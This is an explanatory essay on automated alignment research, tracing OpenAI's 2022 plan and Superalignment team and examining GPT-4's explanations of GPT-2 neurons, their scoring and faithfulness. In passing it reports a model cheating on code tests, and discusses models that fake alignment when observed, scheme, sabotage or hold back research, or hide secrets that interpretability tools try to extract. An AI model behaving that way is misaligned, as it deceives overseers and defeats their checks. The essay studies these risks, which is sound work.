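# Automating alignment research as AI models improve, and whether better assistants give better explanations

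## What automated alignment research is and where the argument began

Automated alignment research means using AI models to do research on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check it. OpenAI built a team around the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now runs a research programme on it. Its most ambitious form aims to align superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People would align an AI that can do alignment research, that AI would help them align a stronger one, and so on. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call this a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper written at the UK government's AI Security Institute to warn about how the approach could fail.

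### What alignment researchers do

Alignment is separate from capability, which is how well a model performs tasks, whatever its aims. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was a strong programmer by the standards of early 2025 but often cheated on the tests meant to check its code. In 2023 he described a harder version of the problem to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He imagined one AI system that wants to help and another that only pretends to when people are watching. The two behave identically under observation, and the researcher has to find out which is which.

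Much of an alignment researcher's working day would be familiar to any machine-learning engineer. Researchers read papers, write code, train models, check the results and argue about what to try next. Some work on theory. OpenAI's current job advertisement, *Researcher, Alignment*, lists duties such as designing evaluations that measure risk, testing how models behave in unusual situations, and running experiments on how alignment changes with more data and computing power. Anthropic's researchers also read long transcripts of what their models did and run behavioural audits, in which one AI puts another in varied scenarios and a judge model grades the second one's behaviour.

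In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a July 2023 podcast interview with Filan, Leike divided this work into two kinds. The first is the ordinary engineering of implementing experiments, running them, and looking at the results. The second is making the choices particular to alignment, such as which experiment to run to learn the most about overseeing a model, or what to do next after finishing a paper. He expected the AI industry to automate the engineering in any case, so his own team's job was to automate the choices. Experts disagree a good deal about those choices, and Leike described the field as still working out the basics.

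### Why researchers fear a gap

In 2023 the standard way to align a language model was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several of the model's answers and pick the one they prefer, and training then pushes the model towards answers of that kind. The method assumes that people can tell which answer is better. They can for a short email, but they may not be able to for a large codebase or a long scientific paper. When they can't, training teaches the model to avoid only the mistakes people would find. Leike told Wiblin that "humans don't scale with AI progress", meaning that reviewers don't get better just because models do.

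Another worry is speed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps developers build even more capable AI. In the other, safe access to capable AI helps people handle the next, more capable systems. He most fears scenarios in which the capability loop takes off while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans". He allows that this danger could be avoided if the safety problem turns out to need little labour, or if developers hold back.

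The human workforce is small. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of five large AI developers, and at under 1% at one of them. These figures are rough, since the reviewers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry, but the workforce would still be small if they were off by a factor of two.

OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Such a system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Fortune describes this work as part of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors with little human intervention. Many safety experts fear recursive self-improvement, while some people in the industry hope it will bring a breakthrough on alignment.

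### OpenAI's plan of 2022

The idea of using AI labour to respond to AI progress took definite form in August 2022, when Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*. They planned to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate AI work, and train them to do alignment research.

OpenAI was already using human feedback in its products. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained this way, to those of an ordinary language model 100 times its size. The additional training took only about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power of GPT-3's original training. The three authors still did not expect the method to be enough for an AI with general human-level abilities, because someone has to be able to judge the AI's work.

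The proposed remedy was to help people with evaluation. Checking a book's summary takes a long time for someone who has not read the book, so OpenAI trained a model that also summarized the chapters, which people could use to check the summary of the book. Another model wrote criticisms of its own summaries, and people who saw the criticisms found 50% more flaws on average. The gain persisted when the flawed summaries came from people whom OpenAI had asked to write something plausible but wrong. Researchers now use the name scalable oversight for techniques in which AI helps people evaluate work that is too difficult for them to judge alone.

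The pillar on research mattered most for the long run. OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable models became, and thought finding one would probably be very difficult. It proposed a more modest target, an aligned system that could make faster and better progress on alignment research than people can. Leike called such a system an alignment MVP, after the start-up term "minimum viable product". AI systems would gradually take over conceiving and testing new methods, while human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing that work. Together they would make each generation of models better aligned than the last. The limitations OpenAI published with the plan included the possibility that even the least capable model able to help would be too dangerous to use.

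### The sentence of May 2023 and the Superalignment team

Nine months later OpenAI tried the idea on a small piece of research. A neuron is one unit inside a neural network, and its activation is a number that varies with the input. OpenAI had GPT-4, then its best model, write a short explanation of what each neuron in the much older GPT-2 responds to, and then score the explanation. OpenAI presented this as a first step in automating alignment research, and found it promising that the approach "scales with the pace of AI development". It said that as future models became more intelligent and more helpful as assistants, "we will find better explanations".

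OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over the same four years. The team's first target was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI could then run in very large numbers. To trust it, the team planned to train it with scalable oversight, search automatically for problems in its behaviour and internals, and finally train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether those checks caught them. The search of its internals included explaining neurons.

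Leike told Filan that he wanted AI to take over 99% or 99.9% of the tasks. He cared about the last fraction because it greatly affects how much research gets done. If all tasks once took people equally long, and AI now does a share *a* of them in almost no time, the same staff can complete 1/(1 − *a*) times as much research. Automating half the tasks doubles the output, automating 99% multiplies it by 100, and automating 99.9% multiplies it by 1,000.

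The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen sources who said that the team had never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra capacity. One source added that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The team's end is therefore weak evidence about whether the research plan could have worked, though it does show how easily such a plan can lose out inside a company that also has products to launch.

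Leike joined Anthropic the same month "to continue the superalignment mission" (quoted in Fortune, 2024), where his new team would work on automated alignment research, among other things. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI, although OpenAI's alignment team still says it aims for techniques that "improve, rather than break, as capabilities grow".

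Anthropic has since tested the idea in experiments. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) opens with the question of how alignment can keep up with models that already help build their successors. It uses the term "automated alignment researcher" for a copy of Claude with the tools to propose ideas, run experiments and analyse the results with little human direction. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) calls automation increasingly important "to let safety research keep pace".

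### The argument in five premises

The broad claim, keeping pace, is that alignment research as a whole speeds up enough to keep up with AI models as they improve. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly argued for it piecemeal, in blog posts and interviews. The combined argument needs five premises.

1. Models will become able to do the research. OpenAI argued in 2022 that this requires only "narrower" systems, with human-level ability in the relevant fields, and that language models suit the job because many of its tasks consist of writing text or code. By January 2026, according to Leike, Claude was writing almost all the research code on Anthropic's alignment team and could carry out standard experimental routines mostly on its own.

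2. People can obtain the models' help and trust it. Leike's own way of asking this, in 2023, was "will it lie to us?" The worst case is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Carlsmith points out that a scheming model could sabotage its research, or simply hold back good work that it was able to do. So a model may have the ability and its developers may still not get the benefit.

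3. Someone can tell good research from bad. The 2022 plan rests on the belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it", especially with AI assistance. Leike's usual illustration is a bug in a program. Once an assistant has pointed to a suspicious line, a person can check that line far more easily than search the entire codebase.

4. Alignment work gains from AI at least as fast as capability work does. Leike accepted, in the conversation with Filan, that a model good enough to do alignment research could also help to make AI more capable. He argued that alignment would still come out ahead. Far more people already work on capability, so if automation helps both groups equally, the smaller one gains more from it.

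5. Methods that researchers find on today's models carry over to much stronger ones. OpenAI expected the transition to be "somewhat continuous". Leike did not imagine a human-level automated researcher setting to work on superintelligence straight away. It would first work out how to align a slightly better version of itself, and that version would take on the next step. Bowkis and colleagues describe the hope in similar terms: if the gap in capability stays small at each step, the research needed for the next model stays within reach of the current one.

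The premises can fail separately. A developer might have honest and able automated researchers, but its alignment research could still fall behind because the same models speed up capability work even more. Or alignment research might keep pace for several generations of models, until the old methods stop working on a new one.

The narrow claim is that more capable assistants will write better explanations of what goes on inside a model. It concerns a single research task, and in 2023 OpenAI had a way to score the results. Someone could consistently accept this claim and reject the broad one, since better explanations of neurons might contribute little to alignment or might arrive more slowly than the models that need explaining. The narrow claim is also much easier to test, because a researcher can have a weaker and a stronger model explain the same neurons and compare the scores.

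## How one language model explains the neurons of another

A language model's answers may not reveal whether it relies on a biased shortcut or is deceiving its users, so researchers also look inside it. One simple way to start is to find out what each neuron responds to. Researchers had done this by hand, which works for a few neurons but, as OpenAI pointed out, not for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's attempt to automate the work in an experiment on the neurons of GPT-2.

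The method uses three models. The subject model contains the neurons to be explained, and here it is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters. The explainer writes an explanation of a neuron, and the simulator uses that explanation to predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 XL processes every token in 48 layers, and each layer contains 6,400 neurons of the kind OpenAI studied, 307,200 in all. Each neuron produces one activation per token, and researchers say it "fires" when the activation is high. The activation depends on both the token and the text before it. Leo Gao, of the OpenAI team, found a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2, and others found a neuron that fires on "together" only after "get".

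### Writing the explanation

The team first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2's training data through the model and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they then picked the five excerpts with the highest single activation. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 received these excerpts as a long list of tokens, each followed by its activation. The team had rescaled the activations to run from 0 to 10, and they included a few solved examples in the prompt to show GPT-4 what sort of answer to give.

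GPT-4 explained each neuron with a phrase. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reports that GPT-4 described one neuron as firing on references to "movies, characters, and entertainment". The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces another example, in which GPT-4 explained the 131st neuron in the fifth layer as responding to citations. That neuron did fire in a passage that quotes the *Testament of Moses* and gives chapter and verse.

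OpenAI deliberately showed GPT-4 only the strongest activations. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (Pichat, Campoli and colleagues, 2024), which reuses OpenAI's data, reports that adding text with weaker activations lowered the scores and that adding more excerpts made little difference. The drawback is that the strongest activations show GPT-4 what a neuron does at its peak but very little about the rest of its range.

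### Scoring the explanation

To test an explanation, the team gave it to the simulator together with text that the explainer had not seen. Without access to the real activations, the simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10 for every token. The predicted activation is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. For example, if 0 and 10 each get a 50% chance, the prediction is 5. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, explain that a special prompt let OpenAI collect the predictions for a whole excerpt in one pass, which takes much less computation than running the simulator once per token.

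The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula that OpenAI's released code uses. Write *a*ᵢ for the real activation on token *i*, *p*ᵢ for the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* for their averages over all the tokens in all the test excerpts. Then

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²]

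The top of the fraction grows when the two series rise above and fall below their averages on the same tokens. The bottom keeps the result between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the predictions follow the real activations exactly, up to scale. For example, if a neuron's activation is always 0 or 10, a simulator that predicts 0 for every 0 and 5 for every 10 still gets a perfect score. A score around 0 means the predictions are no help.

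The choice of test text matters because most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may not catch them firing at all. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a unit that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of all tokens. If its firings were spread evenly, ten random excerpts of 64 tokens would miss it about 94% of the time, and the correlation would be undefined because the real activations would all be 0. OpenAI therefore used a test set of ten excerpts, five in which the neuron fires most strongly and five chosen at random, as Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The random excerpts penalize explanations that are too broad, since these lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting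 Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, note that using so much top-activating text biases the sample, and that researchers accept the bias because scoring hundreds of excerpts per neuron would be expensive.

### A worked example

In this invented example, the test text is "don't stop here don't stop there bus stop full stop", and each word is one token. The neuron's activation is 10 on each "stop" that follows "don't" and 0 on every other token. The explainer has written "fires on *stop*", so the simulator predicts 10 on all four "stop" tokens.

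| Token | don't | stop | here | don't | stop | there | bus | stop | full | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The real activations average 2 and the predicted ones average 4. On the two tokens where the neuron fires, the real and predicted activations deviate from these averages by 8 and 6, so each token's product is 48. On the two false alarms, the deviations are −2 and 6, giving −12 each. On the remaining six tokens, they are −2 and −4, giving 8 each. These products add up to 96 − 24 + 48 = 120, which is the numerator. The squared deviations add up to 160 for the real activations and 240 for the predictions, so the denominator is the square root of 160 × 240, or about 196. The score is 120/196, or about 0.61, even though half of the predicted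 firings are wrong.

The explanation scores even higher on longer text. If the text has another 90 tokens on which the neuron is inactive and the simulator correctly predicts this, the same two hits and two false alarms give a score of 0.70. If "stop" appears in the test text only after "don't", the broad explanation scores 1. That could easily happen, because the top excerpts would all contain "don't stop" and the five random excerpts might not contain "stop" at all. EleutherAI, a research group that built an open-source version of the method in 2024, used a similar "stop" neuron to argue that the score favours broad explanations. Huang and colleagues found many errors even among the highest-scoring explanations.

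### Checks on the score

Correlation measures how well an explanation predicts when a neuron fires. The team had a second score that brings in what the firing does to the model's output. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the paper, describe this "ablation score". The researcher runs GPT-2 with the simulator's predictions in place of the neuron's real activations, and measures how much its predictions of the next token change. The researcher then repeats the run with the neuron fixed at its average activation. The score is

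1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

A score of 1 means that the simulated neuron leaves GPT-2's output unchanged, and a score of 0 means that it is no better a substitute than a constant. The change in output is measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. This test comes closer to what a safety researcher wants to know, but it takes a lot of computation, and the team mostly used correlation after finding that it tracked the ablation score reasonably well.

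The team also worried that GPT-4 might write explanations that helped another copy of GPT-4 predict activations but meant little to people. So they asked people to judge explanations directly, and people tended to prefer the ones with higher scores. Because real neurons have no known correct explanation to check against, the team also wrote "neuron puzzles", artificial patterns of activation for imaginary neurons whose role they had chosen in advance. They then compared GPT-4's explanations with the intended answers.

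### What OpenAI found in 2023

OpenAI published an explanation and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. It reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, which it took to mean that they accounted for most of a neuron's behaviour when it fires strongly. Huang and colleagues later counted about 1,700 at that level. Either count is less than 1% of the neurons.

The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Pichat and colleagues give the average as 0.15, and Chen found 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. The score is a correlation, so its square is the share of the variation in real activations that the predictions can account for, which is 64% at a score of 0.8 and about 2% at 0.15. The typical explanation still carried some information about its neuron. When Chen rescored the 400 neurons with a different simulator, the average was 0.197, and it fell to 0.017 when he swapped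 the explanations between neurons.

Jeffrey Wu, who led the project with William Saunders, described two kinds of failure to TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. Many neurons "activate on five or six different things" with no discernible pattern. In other cases people can see a pattern but GPT-4 can't find it. Explanations written by OpenAI's contractors point to both problems. They were better than GPT-4's, so a better explainer could have improved on GPT-4. But according to Pichat and colleagues they also scored low, which suggests that for many neurons no short phrase would have worked well.

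The wording of the prompt seems to have mattered less. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers in OpenAI's prompt with simpler formats, such as plain text followed by a list of the words on which the neuron fired strongly. That format needed fewer than half as many tokens, and with GPT-4 as the explainer, its explanations scored about the same as those from OpenAI's prompt. Five of the researchers also rated GPT-4's explanations without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Explanations from OpenAI's prompt averaged 4.4 out of 5, but the researchers rated only neurons whose published score was above 0.35, which is well above the average published score.

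OpenAI considered most of the well-explained neurons not very interesting. The highest scores were mostly in the early layers, and scores fell with depth. Pichat and colleagues cite research finding that early layers respond more to features of single words and later layers to sentence structure and meaning, which would be harder to sum up in a phrase. OpenAI also found some more intriguing neurons. One fires on "had" when a sentence is about how things could have been different. Another fires when a sequence breaks its pattern, as in "1, 2, 3, 5". A third fires when the next word is likely to be "from", whatever the current word is.

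The most relevant result for automated alignment research is that the method worked less well on larger subject models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Atkinson and Feucht say that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. This is a problem for OpenAI's hope that the approach will keep up with AI development. Better assistants tend to arrive along with larger models that need explaining, so improvements in the explainer have to raise scores by more than the larger subject models lower them.

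### Revising explanations and changing what needs explaining

Gao was the first on the team to notice that explanations tended to be too broad. Showing GPT-4 only the five top excerpts makes this likely. If all five contain "don't stop", the explanations "fires on *stop*" and "fires on *stop* after *don't*" fit them equally well.

To address this problem, the team had GPT-4 write a first explanation and then propose possible counterexamples, pieces of text on which the explanation might be wrong. The team ran these through GPT-2 to get the neuron's real activations, and GPT-4 used the results to revise its explanation. For the invented neuron above, GPT-4 might propose "the bus will stop here". The neuron's activation on "stop" would be 0, so GPT-4 could add the condition about "don't". The simulator would then predict only the two real firings, raising the score in the worked example from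 0.61 to 1.

Revising the explanations raised their scores. This step is also the part of the method most like research, since GPT-4 proposes a hypothesis, suggests a test and revises the hypothesis based on the result. Revision works because each test can be run on GPT-2 to get a quick and reliable answer, which isn't possible for many questions in alignment.

The team also tried changing what was being explained. Models they trained with different activation functions, the simple formulas that turn a neuron's input into its activation, got better explanation scores. In another experiment, Gao looked for directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of many neurons in a layer, and it has an activation as a neuron does. The procedure starts with a random direction and has GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. It then holds the simulated activations fixed,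 adjusts the direction's weights so that the real activations match them more closely, and repeats the cycle. In layer 10, this brought the average score to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's ordinary neurons.

This large increase suggests that single neurons are often the wrong thing to explain. But part of the increase comes from the procedure, which adjusts each direction until it fits an explanation, so it finds directions that are easy to describe whether or not they matter most in GPT-2's computation.

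### Limits that the authors acknowledged

A neuron's behaviour may be too complicated for the short, ordinary-language explanations OpenAI asked for. The neuron may be polysemantic, representing several unrelated concepts, or it may represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. An explainer model would have trouble describing such a concept accurately, and a human reader would have trouble checking the description.

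The explanations also describe only a correlation between the text and the neuron's activity. They don't cover how earlier parts of the network make the neuron fire, so even a high-scoring explanation could fail badly on text unlike that used to test it. They also don't cover what the firing is for. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on full stops. It could make the model begin the next word with a capital letter, or it could count sentences, and the same explanation would fit both. OpenAI wanted eventually to explain whole circuits, which are groups of neurons and other components that work together to produce a complex behaviour.

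Cost was another obstacle. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million of the units it was studying. Its own scoring methods reduced the total to $1,300.

The longer-term plan was to interpret OpenAI's largest models and look for signs of misalignment before and after release, especially in models that only pretend to be aligned. In the 2023 experiment, the explainer was far more capable than the subject, and there was little reason to fear that it would lie about GPT-2. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger explainer, and one of equal strength might have the same hidden goals. The Decoder quotes the team's hope that "smaller trustworthy models" could do the auditing or at least teach researchers enough to build better methods. But the team had found that more capable explainers got higher average scores, so a developer who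 chose a smaller model because it was easier to trust would probably get worse explanations.

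## Whether more capable assistants give better explanations

OpenAI predicted that future models would find better explanations. It had some data to support this, since more capable explainers had scored higher on average. Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow.

An explanation can be better because it gets a higher score, because it is more faithful (a truer account of what a part of the model does and how), or because it is more useful to someone looking for a dangerous trait such as dishonesty. The evidence from 2023 was about scores, and Bills and colleagues wrote that they still had "a long way to go" before their techniques could reveal dishonesty.

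### What raises the score

A low score can come from a weak explainer or from a poor simulator, which will do badly even with a good explanation. Atkinson and Feucht report that larger simulators did better in OpenAI's tests but still fell short of people. The neuron may also be polysemantic, in which case a more capable explainer can't help much.

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared several explainers on the same task, using features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the activations at one point in a model into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original activations from that list. Researchers train the two together to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible. Each number in the list is the activation of one feature. In Google's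 Gemma 2 9B, the larger autoencoders have about 131,000 features per layer, of which only 30 to 66 are active on an average token. Because so few are active at once, a feature tends to stand for something narrower than a neuron does, so a short phrase is more likely to describe it.

They also made scoring easier and cheaper. In "detection", a scorer model reads an explanation and several texts, then picks the texts it expects to activate the feature. In "fuzzing", some words in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether those words activate the feature. "Embedding" uses a small model to turn the explanation and the texts into vectors, and checks whether the explanation is closer to the texts that activate the feature than to the others. Across 600 features, the ranking by fuzzing was fairly close to the ranking by OpenAI's simulation method, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation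 was 0.44 for detection and 0.33 for embedding.

Models score the explanations because paying people to do it costs too much. For image models, one estimate is that checking a single neuron's explanation by having three people label 50,000 images would cost roughly $600.

The comparison of explainers used more than 500 features. For each feature, the test set had 100 texts that activated it, spread evenly from weak to strong activation, and 100 that did not. The table gives median scores. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, was the scorer for fuzzing and detection.

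| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Llama 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Replacing the small Llama with the large one raised scores by 0.06 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. Replacing the large Llama with Claude raised the embedding score by 0.03 but barely raised the other two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a larger explainer may level off, but they had tuned their prompt for Llama, which may have put Claude at a disadvantage.

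The scores could also understate the improvement, because a scorer that can't make use of a more precise explanation won't give it a higher score. When the small Llama scored the large Llama's explanations, the fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.69, about as much as when the small Llama wrote the explanations and the large one scored them.

Claude and the large Llama matched the human explanations, which GPT-4 had not done in 2023. This may be less impressive than it sounds. In an earlier test on GPT-2's features, EleutherAI compared only 35 explanations by one of its researchers with 350 from each model, and it noted that people don't always write with these scores in mind.

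Explaining features instead of neurons raised scores much more than changing the explainer did. With the large Llama as both explainer and scorer, features in Gemma 2 9B had a median fuzzing score of 0.76, while neurons in the same model scored 0.62, even though the test counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. The gap was wider in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.81 against 0.55. Showing the explainer texts from a feature's whole activation range, instead of only those that activated it most strongly, also raised the fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77, about two thirds of the gain from the larger Llama.

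In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to explaining neurons but allowed several explanations for each. OpenAI's GPT-4o first writes broad explanations of a neuron and splits them into single conditions. A clustering program groups the conditions that mean nearly the same thing. GPT-4o then rewrites each group's explanation in up to five rounds of eight candidates, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

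Liu and colleagues tested this on 200 neurons in each of four layers of three small open models. Without the rewriting, average scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, depending on the model and layer. Rewriting raised the average by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every model and layer. In a check on 20 neurons, the gains had mostly levelled off by the fifth round. The explainer was GPT-4o throughout, so the gain came from feedback and repeated attempts. They did not test whether a stronger explainer would add more.

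These scores can't be fairly compared with OpenAI's much lower average of about 0.15, because Liu and colleagues chose the neurons that fired most often and gave each one several explanations. The rewriting also favours any wording that suits the simulator, a specially trained Llama model, whether or not it helps a human reader. For one neuron, an older method had produced a description of US city names such as Auburn and Corvallis. The new system produced three descriptions, which look like one concept at three levels of breadth: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to a notable institution or event, and the names of any populated places in the world.

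More capable explainers get higher scores, at least up to the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large 2024 model and the best explainer in these comparisons. It is unclear how much today's far stronger models would improve on those scores.

### Whether the explanations match the mechanism

Huang and colleagues tested how far high-scoring explanations can be trusted. They randomly picked 300 neurons for which OpenAI's explanations scored at least 0.8, and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

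To test whether a neuron fired on everything its explanation described, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test whether it fired on anything else, they searched a large collection of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. They then checked the sentences by hand and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones.

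On average, the neurons fired in 64% of the cases their explanations described, and the explanations covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired. GPT-4 explained one neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron didn't fire on "Thursday" and did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The explanation score did not predict how accurate an explanation would be (the correlation was −0.1). But all 300 neurons had scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations are hard to detect in such a narrow range, so the score may still separate good explanations from bad ones across all neurons. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 wrote the explanations from only the strongest activations.

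In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the neurons affect GPT-2's output as their explanations suggest. Suppose GPT-2 is completing the sentence "The year after 2023 is". The researcher replaces one neuron's activation with the value it had when GPT-2 processed "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, GPT-2 should now output 2001. They ran tests like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, replacing from 1% to 100% of a layer's neurons at once.

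Neurons picked using GPT-4's explanations changed the answer about as often as neurons picked at random, and did somewhat better only for numbers. Neurons picked by directly measuring which ones fire on the relevant words did far better, and in the first layer the top 20% of them accounted for 80% of the effect. So some neurons did matter, and the explanations mostly didn't identify them. But no single neuron changed the answer by itself on any of the tasks, which again suggests that neurons are often the wrong unit to explain.

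This study is strong evidence that GPT-4's explanations were unfaithful in 2023. It can't show whether a better explainer's would be more faithful, because it tested only one explainer. A better explainer might at least be less vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and a reader can't tell whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is precise enough for these explanations and suggest using a programming language instead.

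Showing the explainer what a feature does to the model's output is another way to get closer to the mechanism. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although no simple pattern in the input explains when it is active. To score such explanations, they amplified a feature while the model wrote up to eight tokens, then measured how much more likely a second model judged the explanation to be after reading the text. Many features that did poorly on fuzzing did well on this test. The explainer was Llama 3.1 8B, so even a small model could write useful explanations once it had the right information.

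Agents can also gather the information themselves. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, a 2024 system in which GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, investigates parts of an image-recognition model. It can generate or edit a picture, measure how strongly a neuron responds, and plan its next experiment. For artificial neurons with a known function, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an older one-step method, and slightly preferred them to explanations written by people.

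The results were less encouraging for language models. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on six tasks whose circuits researchers had already mapped by hand. In one task, the model being studied has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The agent had to explain what each component of the circuit contributes. It could check which earlier words a component draws on, replace the component's output with its output on a different prompt, and write new prompts. It made about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

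The agent's explanations agreed with the published ones fairly often. But the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, did about as well when it couldn't run experiments and had to answer in one go from a fixed set of results. The comparison therefore measured the value of autonomy, not of a more capable explainer.

Haklay and colleagues also concluded that agreement with published work is a poor test. Claude appeared to have memorised at least one of the published analyses, and could guess others from superficial clues. This matters for the narrow claim because a newer model has probably been trained on more of the literature and could score higher from memory alone. Some of the published descriptions were also doubtful. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in a check on 150 passages, that word got the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues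 propose testing instead whether components with similar descriptions can replace one another inside the model, although they say this solves only some of the problems.

Researchers have made progress on faithfulness by improving the tests and giving explainers better information. None of these studies shows that a more capable explainer produces a more faithful explanation when given the same information.

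### Whether explanations help to find dangerous traits

A developer worried about a model's behaviour needs explanations that help predict what it will do. A 2023 benchmark tested whether several interpretability methods produce such explanations. GPT-4 predicted how a model would answer in new scenarios, with or without an explanation. Explanations that the researchers knew to be correct improved GPT-4's predictions, so the test could detect a useful explanation. None of the interpretability methods consistently did better than no explanation.

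Since then, some researchers have trained models to read activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built models, called oracles, that take activations and a question in ordinary language as input and answer in words. They run the model being studied on some text, record its activations, and add these to the oracle's own activations at reserved places in a prompt, next to a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

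The oracle is a copy of the subject model, trained further on about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about instructions that the subject model received. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicts the words before or after the ones that produced the activations. None of the training used activations from models with hidden aims or secrets.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to hide something. Twenty of these models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looks inside the model. In another test, the subject model followed coded instructions without revealing them. The oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool of that kind. When the researchers trained models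 to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, the oracle matched existing tools at working out what had changed.

This is progress on a task that resembles a safety audit, although the oracle still missed the secret word about four times in five. In one of the three tests with secrets, a method that used only the model's text did better than looking inside the model. The strongest text-only method was to have the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

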